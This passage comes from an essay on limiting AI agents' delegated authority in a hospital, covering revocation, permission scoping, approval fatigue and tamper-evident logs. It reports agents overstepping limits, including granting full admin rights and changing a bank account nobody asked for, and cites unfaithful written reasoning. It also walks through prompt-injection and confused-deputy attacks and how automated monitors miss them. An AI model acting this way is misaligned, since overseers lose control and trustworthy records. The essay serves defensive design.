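Full delegation amounts to impersonation and gives up attenuation. Permissions are not the only reason to limit the length of a delegation chain. Tomašev and colleagues worry that each agent in a long chain will follow an instruction without question as long as it breaks no hard rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start can pass through many agents.

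*Overlaying Governance* represents each delegation as a link in a graph, which software checks at every request. An agent may open a document only if a chain of valid links runs to the agent from a person who may open that document, and the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation. In the paper's example, a planning agent delegates the right to read documents to one helper and the right to change program code to another. The first helper reads a document that contains an instruction to push code into live use. The helper may believe the instruction, but it cannot carry it out because no link gives it access to the code.

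In the largest test on folders and documents, adding agents and delegations raised the median check time from about 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The average more than doubled because a few checks became much slower. The framework also leaves the hospital to define which of two scopes is narrower. One ward is obviously narrower than all wards, but it is less clear whether "payroll summaries" is narrower than "anonymised staff records".

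### Two helpers and one wheelchair

Even when each agent's permissions are correctly narrowed, the task as a whole can still lack a limit. Suppose a ward manager asks the central agent to buy one wheelchair. The agent sends two helpers to different suppliers, each with permission to buy one. Both helpers buy a wheelchair, so the ward ends up with two. Zhou and Zhang use a similar example to show that an agent can hold valid credentials for an act that is no longer authorised, because another agent has used up the task's allowance.

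The blast-radius theorem does not prevent this, because it covers only a single chain from lender to borrower. In the calendar example, the helper had 0.56 left. If the central agent had appointed three such helpers at once, and the gateway did not keep one total for all of them, each could have changed a team document. The total would then have been 0.14 + 3 × 0.40 = 1.34, which exceeds the central agent's own ceiling of 1.00.

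One remedy is to divide the allowance so that the shares never add up to more than the whole. With €1,000 to spend, each of two helpers gets €500, and neither needs to know what the other is doing. But one of them may find the right equipment for €800 and be unable to buy it, even though the other has spent nothing. This remedy also fails when the allowance can't be divided, as with permission to buy one wheelchair.

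The other remedy is a shared record. Before ordering, a helper reserves the wheelchair there in one indivisible step, as with refunds. The second helper then finds nothing left to reserve and has to stop. If a supplier does not answer, the reservation stays in place until somebody rings to find out whether the order went through. The record has to cover any agents the helpers appoint. Zhou and Zhang would also have it note which version of the grant authorised each order, so that people can match a later withdrawal to the orders it affects. Macaroons could help with keeping count, because every macaroon derived from the same original contains the same random number, and a supplier's system that issued the original could count purchases against that number.

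### How authority ends

The simplest way to end a helper's authority is to have it expire. In a macaroon, time limits accumulate like other restrictions, so a helper's authority cannot outlast the central agent's. Expiry works even if everyone forgets about the task or the helper stops responding. However, somebody has to guess how long the task will take. Too short a limit can cut the helper off halfway through a job such as a payroll run, while too long a limit leaves it with access after it has finished.

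A grant should therefore end early if its task is complete. When the central agent reports that it has answered the overtime question, the grant server can cancel the agent's grant and the helper's. The server can accept the report without checking it, because a false one does little damage beyond an interruption. But the agent may fail to report, so the grants still need an expiry time.

The initiator may also lose the authority in the middle of a task, for instance when a shift ends or a ward manager moves to another job. With ordinary tokens, the hospital would have to find every token derived from the manager's authority or wait for them all to expire. In the graph that *Overlaying Governance* describes, the hospital only has to remove the manager's own permission. Every agent whose access depended on the manager then fails its next check, however far down the chain it is. However, every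 check needs an up-to-date graph, whereas a system that issued a macaroon can verify it with its own key.

### Withdrawal while work is in progress

Suppose the payroll office discovers that an invoice is fraudulent and tells the central agent to stop the payment. The agent acknowledges the instruction, the hospital revokes the agent's token, and the agent's program exits. An hour later the money leaves the account, because a helper had already put the payment in the bank's queue.

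Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case like this to show that none of the three signals proves that the authority has ended. Queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials that the agent passed on can all survive it. Their remedy has four steps:

1. A central ledger retires the current version of the authority, after which nobody can issue new grants under it.
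2. Each target system sets up a fence, a check at the point where acts take effect that rejects anything relying on the retired version.
3. Each system reports what it accepted before its fence was up and what is still open. A coordinator also matches the messages that systems sent with those that others received, so that it does not miss work in transit.
4. The coordinator confirms that the authority has ended only if every report has arrived and they agree. If it knows of remaining work, it reports that the authority is still live. If a report is missing, it reports that it cannot tell, however long it has waited.

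In Zhu and Wang's tests, a delayed act still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in one run that retired the authority without fences. It failed in both runs that retired the authority and used fences. These were small simulations that didn't involve any outside company's systems, so they show that the logic works but not that a bank would cooperate. If a supplier offers no way to block pending work or check its status, the coordinator may never get a definite answer. The hospital should find out which suppliers have this limitation before its agents start placing orders with them.

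Even a perfect procedure for withdrawing authority cannot reverse what has already happened. The table follows Zhou and Zhang's account of what withdrawal can do at each stage.

| Stage | Effect of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| The agent has not yet opened a record | Blocks the reading |
| The agent has read the record and kept a copy | Blocks further reading, but other rules have to control the copy |
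| The agent has submitted a payment | Stops it only if the bank can still cancel it |
| The recipient has received an email | None |
| A request timed out and nobody knows the outcome | Blocks a retry, but does not reveal whether the first attempt worked |

Zhu and Wang treat getting the money back as a separate task that needs its own authority. The hospital's agent has just lost its authority over the payment, so it cannot use it to recall the money. The finance office has to issue a new grant or call the bank itself.

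### An agent with several lenders

Suppose the hospital's personnel and payroll offices use the same translation agent for letters to staff, and that agent passes finished letters to a printing company's agent. If the personnel office withdraws its delegation, the hospital could cut off the translation agent and every agent after it in the chain. That would also stop payroll's letters, even though nobody has withdrawn payroll's delegation.

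Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should lose authority only if every path by which it received that authority used the withdrawn link. Let G be the graph of delegations, e the withdrawn link, and reach(G) the set of agents that some chain connects to an original source of authority. The agents that lose authority are

reach(G) ∖ reach(G without e),

where ∖ means "except those in". With payroll's link still in place, the set is empty. If the personnel office had been the only lender, the set would contain both the translation agent and the printing company's agent. A hospital that searched only its own records would miss the second one.

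The calculation must be done separately for each permission. If personnel lent the translation agent access to disciplinary letters and payroll lent it access to tax forms, the agent should lose access to the letters when personnel withdraws, even if payroll's link remains. Zhu and Wang let a job in progress continue after a withdrawal only if it moves explicitly to another authority that is sufficient on its own. Otherwise, a letter that personnel had cancelled could go out because payroll uses the same translator.

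If both offices withdraw at once, the software has to remove both links before it looks for alternative paths. If it checks each link separately, it finds an alternative path both times, and the translation agent keeps authority that nobody grants any more. In Liu and colleagues' tests on randomly generated graphs, checking links one at a time missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches.

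They also replayed withdrawals in 25 workflow cases built with LangGraph, a common toolkit for agents. In all 320 withdrawals where another lender remained, their rule kept the shared agent working, while cutting off the whole branch stopped it. They designed the workflows themselves, but sharing does not seem peculiar to them. Of 47 workflow graphs they extracted from public software, 31 had a step that more than one other step led to.

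VERA's rule assumes that authority from any one lender is enough. Where two payroll officers must both agree to a payment, the agent's authority should end when either officer withdraws it, but the rule would preserve it. The rule is also wrong when an attacker has taken over the agent, because the hospital should then cut the agent off completely, whoever else has lent it authority. Tomašev and colleagues would automate this by cancelling tokens along the whole chain when a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. A false alarm would also stop payroll's letters, though that is usually easier to repair than a theft.

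VERA does not solve the problem of delay. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how many acts could slip through as

v × (TTL + δ),

where v is the rate at which agents act, TTL is how long a system relies on an old answer, and δ is how long the news of a withdrawal takes to arrive. At two acts a second, with answers kept for five minutes and news that takes ten seconds, the estimate is 2 × 310 = 620 acts. Keeping answers for only 20 seconds would reduce it to 60, but the systems would have to ask far more often.

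### Where standing permissions make sense

These controls add overhead, and Tomašev and colleagues do not want them for every task. For routine, low-stakes work that is easy to reverse, they would give agents standing permissions by default, based on facts such as membership of an organisation or a safety certificate. In areas such as health care, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. They count drafting an email or flagging a database entry as reversible, and sending the email or deleting the database as irreversible.

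Granting permissions task by task need not slow the hospital's work much. In the tests reported in *Overlaying Governance*, recording a new delegation took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds, a delay nobody at the hospital would notice. Waiting for a person's approval would take longer, but the hospital can issue most task grants by rule without asking anyone.

Reliability is a better argument for standing permissions. If agents need a grant for everything, a failure of the grant server stops all their work. Suppose the server fails to answer one request in a thousand. If staff ask about the ward rota 2,000 times a day, about two requests fail each day, and a standing permission would prevent these failures. If they ask for three changes of bank account a day, about one request fails each year. A standing permission to change bank accounts would prevent about one delay a year for the payroll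 office, but it would also let a thief who took over the agent redirect anyone's salary at any time.

Standing permissions are therefore most useful and least risky for frequent, harmless requests. Reversibility alone does not make a request harmless, however, since nobody can undo the reading of a confidential record. Tomašev and colleagues would also let agents earn standing permissions through a good reputation, but they concede that an agent could inflate its reputation score by accepting only easy tasks.

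A stricter test would allow a standing permission only if everyone who can use the agent may already do what it permits. If every employee may see the ward rota, the agent's standing permission to read it gives no employee new access, so none of them can use the agent as a confused deputy to see it. An outsider's hidden instruction could still get the agent to read the rota, but the agent would need a task grant to send it outside the hospital. The permission should exclude restricted entries, such as the shifts of a nurse who has a stalker, and helpers should not inherit it automatically.

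By this test, the hospital's agent could have standing permission to read the general rota, look up switchboard numbers and check which meeting rooms are free. It would need a task grant to look up a nurse's leave balance because most people who use the agent are not allowed to see the balance, even though the lookup is routine and involves reading only one number.

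## Who may widen the limits

The hospital's agent needs a task grant to look up a leave balance only because a rule requires one. Whoever can edit that rule can add leave balances to the agent's standing permissions, then payroll, then patient charts, until the agent again holds the login that opens all four systems. With a few edits, a person who alone controls the agent's limits can therefore create a super-administrator, an account that can do anything in the organisation's systems, even if their own login opens none of them.

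### Three ways to set a limit

People can write rules, such as "no web requests after opening the staff database". The hospital can also cap an agent's permissions by role or department, so that an agent working for payroll never gets access to patient charts. Or a model can read each request and infer which permissions the request needs.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) combines three checks. The agent gets a permission only if the department's ceiling includes it, a model predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids combining it with the other permissions. The model is separate from the agent and reads the user's request, and the agent has no input into the prediction.

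This July study produced entirely synthetic test data but did not yet test the design. A language model invented 600 requests from staff at a fictional software company with six departments. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions, from a list of 15, needed to carry it out. One expert relabelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's labels and disagreed with the model on at least one permission in 20 of them. On review, the expert attributed half of those disagreements to human error. The expert and the model agreed on how sensitive the data was in only 60% of cases, too few for Noyan to use those ratings.

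The first set of ceilings, which was derived from the company's written policy, was also too low. In 46 instances, the ceilings excluded a permission that a request needed, mostly for plausible work. The engineers, for example, could not read email. After the ceilings and the policy were corrected, a new set of requests produced only three such conflicts. People who write ceilings from a policy document probably do forget to allow for ordinary work, though here a model had invented that work.

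In September, Noyan trained a small model on 500 of the requests and tested the design on the other 100 (*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, 2026). Each permission is worth one to three points depending on its risk, and all 15 permissions total 31 points.

| Limits in force | Points removed, compared with granting everything | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
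|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling alone | 27.9% | 2% |
| Model alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and model | 84.4% | 23% |
| Ceiling, model and written rules | 84.4% | 23% |

The last column matters as much as the middle one, because granting nothing at all would score 100% in the middle column. The model was still fairly precise, since only about 0.5 of the roughly 4.9 points remaining per task were unnecessary. But nearly a quarter of tasks could not finish without further permission. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should fail fewer than 10% of tasks at a precision of at least 0.90, and no setting achieved both.

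The ceiling seems to add almost nothing to the model because nobody was attacking. Someone who can influence the wording of a request can get the model to grant too much, and the ceiling then limits the damage. The written rules also mattered only when the model was unavailable. They then cut three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in a forbidden pair, so it would be better to apply such rules when the agent tries to use the second permission.

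A real hospital would probably see worse results, because the requests, the labels and the rules all came from the same fictional policy.

### Asking without granting

Even limits that fit a task perfectly at the start can become too narrow during the work. An agent investigating a fault may not learn that it needs to see the program's code until it reads the first report. It must therefore be able to ask for more authority, but never to grant it to itself.

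*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) turns this rule into a design. An agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets a wider envelope, within which a separate program, the issuer, may lend it more permissions for a limited time. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling that rules out certain combinations of permissions for every agent. If the agent keeps borrowing the same permission, the software proposes adding it to the baseline, but only the owner can approve the change, because frequent use is evidence that the agent needs the permission, not that it is safe for the agent to hold it permanently.

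An agent can break the rule indirectly by widening its limits in a settings file that it can edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on the company's coding agent that blocks, among other things, changes to the agent's own permission settings. An agent that manages accounts can also break the rule through the roles it assigns. In an incident inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing and the agent chose a role with full administrative control, but the check caught the mismatch.

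An agent can also persuade others to give it more authority. To prevent this, Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the input to the check, and Parkinson and colleagues propose that the issuer, rather than the agent, write the explanation shown to the owner. The credential an agent uses to request authority also needs limits. Surapani and colleagues propose that it prove only which program is making the request, because it could otherwise come to grant access to everything.

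### Looking for another plan first

Before asking, the agent should check whether it can do the job with what it has. Zhou and Zhang write this as a search. Let g be the goal, Π_q(g) the plans that achieve it to at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the current grant. The agent looks for a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

Suppose a manager asks an agent how many shifts Ward 7 lost to sickness in October, and the agent's grant covers only the rota, which marks sick days. The agent could count the shifts in the rota, or it could collect the sick notes and send them to an outside analysis service. Both plans give the right number, but only the first fits the grant. If the agent proposed only the second, an approver who checked it for unnecessary permissions would find none, because that plan needs all the permissions requested. The agent could have avoided requesting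 them by choosing the first plan.

If no plan fits, the agent can request a specific extension, offer a lesser result or ask the user to clarify. The manager should set the quality threshold q, which affects how often the agent asks. An agent that set q itself could justify almost any request by demanding more precision than the manager wanted.

Models do not search this way reliably. In the tests on simulated workplace tasks, many switched to a more powerful tool after one temporary error. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing the agent a price for each permission, drawn from a limited budget. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is

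(sum of the weights of the extra permissions held) × 1/(1 − φ),

where reading has weight 1 and writing 3, and φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. The combination here is untrusted text, private data and a way to affect the outside world.

In their example, an agent that has read public comments has one of the three, so reading a program's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding permission to change the code brings in the second and raises the rate to 4 × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first, borrows write access only once it understands the fault, and returns both permissions after 12 minutes uses 93 units, including the surcharge. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would use 240. These figures come from a small simulation with invented rates. It is not known whether a model would change its plans to save units.

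### How often human approval fails

When an agent can't find a plan that stays within its permissions, a person may have to decide whether to widen them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 97% by August. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

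The August post also describes a controlled test in which a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a model to review each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

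Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also had less at stake than a payroll officer whose office would be responsible for a mistake. Still, the gap is very large. Having people review every command as well would have added little, since they caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

Evidence from real work is weaker. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents for public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved,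 which would justify more approvals and fewer comments.

Some approval requests don't give even a careful person enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed the command to run a script but not what the script would do. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them.

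Too many requests can therefore lead users to grant standing permissions again. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Software that turns ten approvals into a permanent rule could give an agent standing permission based on hurried decisions.

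### Asking less often

People do not automatically pay more attention to permission requests when they receive fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. One group had to allow or deny every action. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the rest for the participants to decide. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things.

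The third group saw only 10.9 requests on average but blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action and 54% for the group with the model. For 114 of their 140 rules, they had chosen "ask", which only postpones the decision, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, though the study cannot show this. Yan also added some participants to that group without random assignment.

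Asking people to approve larger decisions may work better than asking them about each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Many of those plan rejections must be about quality and not safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

Software can also combine or reuse approvals. In a simulated attack by Parkinson and colleagues, a hidden instruction makes an agent request access to one private code project after another. The issuer gives it temporary access to the first eight, then combines the next 22 requests into one question for the owner, who can see at once that summarising public comments should not require 22 private projects. ConLeash, tested with 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), reuses an approval only within stated limits on the tool and its arguments.

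Automatic checks reduce the number of approval requests the most, but they also make mistakes. In Anthropic's March tests, its check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its authority. In the missed cases, the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A hospital could use such a check to block suspicious actions within an agent's existing permissions, but it should not let the check expand those permissions.

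### Breaking the glass

Sometimes a patient could die while a doctor waits for permission. Hospitals let doctors authorise themselves in such cases, through a procedure called "break the glass", after the glass cover on a fire alarm. A doctor whose login does not cover an unconscious patient's chart gives a reason, opens the chart at once and accepts that someone may review the decision later.

Exceptional access easily becomes routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had used it to open about half of 100,000 patient records. Reviewing those 50,000 records at five minutes each would take one person more than two years. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital's logs and found such access too frequent and widespread to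 count as exceptional.

Stated reasons can become a formality as well, at least in the related case of drug-safety warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that staff selected no reason for 37.7% of the warnings they overrode. Of the reasons they typed instead, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC". *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, describes nurses overriding the usual checks out of habit or to avoid a queue.

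Giving everyone wide access from the start is not a good answer either. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection announced fines of up to 30 million kronor for seven of the eight care providers it had audited (*Deficiencies in how healthcare providers control staff access to patient journal data*, 2020). The audits mainly examined whether the providers had analysed what access their staff needed.

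Letting an agent break the glass would remove most of the safeguards that make the procedure tolerable. A doctor opens one chart, knowing that a false reason could end a career, while an agent faces no such threat and could open thousands of charts before anyone read the first alert. The agent would also write a fluent, plausible reason every time, never "CCCC", even when an outsider had made up the emergency in an email.

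The agent should therefore be able to report an emergency but not declare one. If it notices that a doctor needs a blocked chart, it can offer the emergency button, and the doctor can press it. Pressing it should immediately alert a reviewer and grant access that covers only that patient and expires within hours. The hospital can authorise a few protective acts in advance, such as freezing payments, for emergencies when nobody is available.

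Emergency accounts for technical staff can have stricter rules. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) proposes accounts that have no standing permissions and can only be used to request temporary access. Several people must approve each request, and using the account immediately alerts the security team. Waiting for these approvals could be acceptable when a server fails, but it would be too slow when a patient is in cardiac arrest.

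### Who limits the people who set the limits

Every design so far relies on someone to set the ceilings and envelopes. Parkinson and colleagues explicitly exclude misuse by those people from their threat model, and Noyan assumes that the program issuing credentials is trustworthy. A critic could fairly say that the hospital has moved unlimited power from the agent to a policy administrator.

There is still a gain, because rules change far less often than agents act. A hospital that issues 500 task grants a day might change its rules five times a week, and people can examine five changes properly. Whoever can change a rule also need not be able to benefit from the change.

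David Clark and David Wilson made this separation of duties central to their 1987 model of commercial computer security. In it, people can change important data only through approved programs, and a list records who may run which program on which data. Whoever approves a program or edits its entries in the list may not run it. At the hospital, the policy administrator could allow the agent to change bank accounts but not ask it to change one, and a payroll officer could ask for a change but not alter the rule, so neither could redirect a salary alone.

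The hospital can also require two people for every change that widens a limit. How much this helps depends on how carefully they look. If each catches a bad change 13.6% of the time, like Anthropic's testers, and they judge independently, together they catch

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%.

If each approver catches 90%, together they catch 99%. Two-person approval therefore suits a handful of rule changes much better than hundreds of daily requests. The hospital should record each change in a log that the administrator cannot edit, and notify the office whose data the change affects. It could also delay non-urgent changes by a day to give the office time to object.

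*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes dividing power further. Agents write the rules for particular tasks, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge the results. Only people can change the basic rules, but the proposal does not limit the people who write them. A hospital also has little reason to let its agents write rules.

Separation of duties fails if the two people conspire, as Clark and Wilson acknowledged. They suggested choosing people for a task at random. If the administrator has one accomplice among nine possible second approvers, there is a one in nine chance of drawing that person, and each failed attempt reveals the proposal to an honest colleague.

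The identity system is a harder problem because someone who can create accounts and reset passwords can log in as both approvers, and the record will show two people agreeing. The hospital can give control of accounts to a different team and require two people to reset an approver's login. But someone at the hospital or an outside supplier also maintains the computers that run those checks, and adding another pair of approvers at each level only moves the problem to the level below.

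The remaining risk is that the person in charge misuses the agent. A hospital director who wants to read the mail of every union representative normally needs a technician to open the mailboxes, and the technician may refuse or tell someone. An agent with access to every system needs only the instruction, so whoever commands it can use all of that access. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument about whole countries. Leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI systems that obey one person could remove that need.

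Under bounded authority, the director's instruction carries only the authority of the director's office, which does not include access to other people's mail. Two other people would have to agree to widen that authority, and either could refuse, as the technician could. That protection is weak if the director can replace them both.

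## Records and responsibility

If a director replaced both approvers and widened the agent's limits, an investigator could still find out later, provided the hospital kept a record that the director could not alter. Records also help when an agent makes a mistake and people have to correct and explain it. Limits on authority help with this only if the hospital can establish afterwards whose authority the agent was using.

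### Two log entries for the same change

Suppose employee 2291's wages don't arrive on 25 November. The payroll office finds that the agent changed the employee's bank account on 12 November, and that the new account belongs to a stranger. The log could contain either of these entries, depending on how the hospital built its agent.

| | Short entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 November, 14:32 | 12 November, 14:32 |
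| Initiator | – | clerk 118 |
| Capacity | – | for the payroll office |
| Agent | central agent | central agent |
| Task grant | – | no. 5530: one change of bank account, until 14:40 |
| Target | employee 2291 | employee 2291, live payroll system |
| Exact action | update | replace account ending 8052 with account ending 4471 |
| Sensitivity | – | high: a second officer must approve (officer 131 did) |
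| Rule | – | rule 27, version 6 |
| Result | success | success |

The short entry shows little more than that the agent made the change. A clerk's request, an outsider's hidden instruction and a bad guess by the agent would all have produced the same entry. With the full entry, the office can speak to clerk 118 and officer 131, compare the new number with the one on the employee's form, and look up who approved version 6 of the rule.

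| Question after the mistake | Short entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which program made the change? | yes | yes |
| Who asked for it, and for which office? | no | yes |
| Who else approved it? | no | yes |
| Which rule allowed it? | no | yes |
| Which other changes could have the same fault? | any the agent made | those with the same rule, clerk or approver |
| Was clerk 118 really at the keyboard? | no | no |

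The question about other changes can be the most urgent. If the agent carries out 500 tasks a day and three of them change a bank account, the hospital would have to examine all 6,500 tasks from the 13 days since 12 November if it had only the short entries, but just 39 if it had the full ones. Neither kind of entry would show that a thief had taken over the clerk's session, so the hospital also needs its login records.

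A short log entry can also mislead. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six security agencies from five countries wrote in May 2026, describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. This is a confused deputy problem. The agent's trusted account performs every act, so the logs look legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice.

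A permission and the action taken under it should be recorded together. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp describe a system that signed the permissions and the request separately. An attacker attached a different request to a valid set of permissions, and the fix was to cover both with a single signature. A hospital that logs permissions and actions separately, then matches them by time, has a similar weakness.

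### Making changes to the log visible

Someone who redirects an employee's wages has a good reason to edit the log afterwards. Tallam would sign every record and link the records so that an alteration shows. In a simple version, the hospital's log would work like this:

1. The enforcement point writes an entry, e₁, and computes a fingerprint from it with a hash function: h₁ = H(e₁).
2. For each later entry, it includes the previous fingerprint in the calculation: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).
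3. It signs each result with a private key, which neither the agent nor the people who manage the log can use. Anyone can check the signature, but only the key's holder can produce it.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the hospital, such as its external auditor.
5. To check the log, the auditor recomputes the fingerprints from the first entry onwards and compares them with the ones received.

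Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and someone changes an account number in entry 900. That entry's fingerprint changes, and so do the 100 that follow, so the last one no longer matches the auditor's copy. Deleting or reordering entries has the same effect. Someone who stole the signing key could rebuild the whole chain, and only the auditor's copies would expose the fraud. Those copies don't cover entries made since the last hourly message, so the thief could rewrite or delete those entries undetected.

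A Merkle tree, which Tallam also allows, combines the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left. At 500 a day, a year's log has 182,500 entries. An auditor who holds the final fingerprint can verify any one entry with at most 18 other fingerprints, without reading the rest of the log.

Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions in a "tamper-proof" manner, but these methods only reveal tampering and do not stop anyone from deleting the log. In another scenario in the six-agency guidance, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would deny agents write access to logs and require a person to review every request to delete a log before it goes ahead.

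An intact chain can also contain a false entry, or lack an entry for an act that bypassed the enforcement point, so the hospital should compare its log with the payroll system's. In Tallam's design, each system that carries out part of a decision signs a short report of what it did, with a reference number linking the report to the decision. If a report is missing, the investigator can see the gap but can't conclude from it that nothing happened.

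Incomplete records can still limit what an investigator has to consider. If the log is missing for the helper that analysed Ward 7's overtime, but the helper's grant covered only reading, it should not have been able to change anyone's hours. Tallam tested this kind of reasoning on a thousand simulated workflows, and the reconstruction never left out an action that had occurred. The reasoning depends on permissions having been enforced, however, so it doesn't help when the hospital suspects that enforcement failed.

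### Why the agent's explanation is not enough

If the agent were asked why it changed the account, its answer would be no more reliable than the PocketOS agent's "confession". Reasoning that a model writes down before acting is better evidence, though still incomplete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints to the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but a payroll office cannot tell from the explanation alone which is true of its model.

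An attacker can also supply the agent's explanation for its actions. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to conclude that the employee has changed banks, the agent may sincerely report that it was following the employee's wishes.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording an agent's reasoning and having monitoring software flag differences between what the agent said it would do and what it did. This is sensible because an explanation can suggest where to look. The log should label the explanation as the agent's statement and keep it separate from facts that the enforcement point established. The original request is better evidence of a change's purpose. Bucci and colleagues point out that current systems record that someone consented, but not why, so the hospital would also have to store the request.

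### Four ways to lose someone's wages

The hospital still owes employee 2291 the wages, whatever went wrong. Who is accountable within the hospital depends on where the mistake occurred, and the missing payment could have at least four causes.

**The clerk requested the wrong account.** The employee's form has an account ending in 4417, but the clerk typed 4471. The request, the grant and the act all match, so the payroll office is responsible for the change. The clerk made the mistake and officer 131 missed it. A fair inquiry would ask how many approvals the officer had already handled that afternoon. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for an automated system over which they had little control. A log with a name in every entry makes such people easy to find.

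**The agent went beyond the request.** In this case, the clerk asked only for a new home address. The grant covered the whole staff record, and the agent also changed the bank account because an attached letter mentioned one. The log shows one requested change and two completed changes. The payroll office did not ask for the second, and, as Bucci and colleagues put it, only the person or institution behind an agent can face sanctions. The hospital therefore needs to name an owner for the agent before putting it into service. The owner is responsible for anything the agent does beyond its requests, and whoever drafted the grant is responsible for how much access it gave.

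**The rule was too loose.** A thief used the clerk's session, and rule 27 did not yet require a second officer. Every component worked as designed. The thief bears most of the blame, but the office that owns the rule must explain why one login was enough to redirect a salary. The record of rule changes shows who approved that version and whether anyone objected.

**The system enforced a good rule badly.** Rule 27 required a second officer, but either the enforcement point was still using last month's copy, or it refused the change and the payroll system made the change anyway. The team that runs the software is responsible, unless the contract assigns responsibility to the supplier. Bucci and colleagues would separate the component that decides from the one that enforces, because otherwise an investigator may be unable to tell a bad decision from a good one that the system ignored.

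Real incidents will often combine these, for example when someone makes a careless request under a loose rule. Responsibility is harder still to assign when several agents are involved. The six-agency guidance describes a wrong payment produced by separate planning, retrieval and execution agents, whose logs are too fragmented for anyone to tell which agent caused it. Bucci and colleagues mention that in human organisations, people who delegate are by default responsible for what their delegates do, unless they can show that someone else should be. This is useful for a hospital because a missing record then counts against whoever should have kept it.

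### When an outsider relied on the agent

The law of agency has a more developed answer for human agents. Agents who act within their actual authority bind the principal and usually owe the other party nothing. If they exceed that authority, the principal is generally not bound. The other party can sue them for claiming authority they lacked, and the principal can sue them for losses they caused.

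Apparent authority, also called ostensible authority, is the main exception. Suppose a hospital has told a supplier to accept any order from its purchasing clerk, but has privately limited the clerk to ordering one wheelchair. If the clerk orders ten, the hospital must pay for all of them because the supplier reasonably relied on what the hospital had said. The hospital may then try to recover the loss from the clerk. The appearance of authority has to come from the hospital, so the clerk's own claim to have it is not enough. The hospital can also ratify an order it never authorised by adopting it afterwards with knowledge of the material facts. A full log makes it easier to show what the hospital knew.

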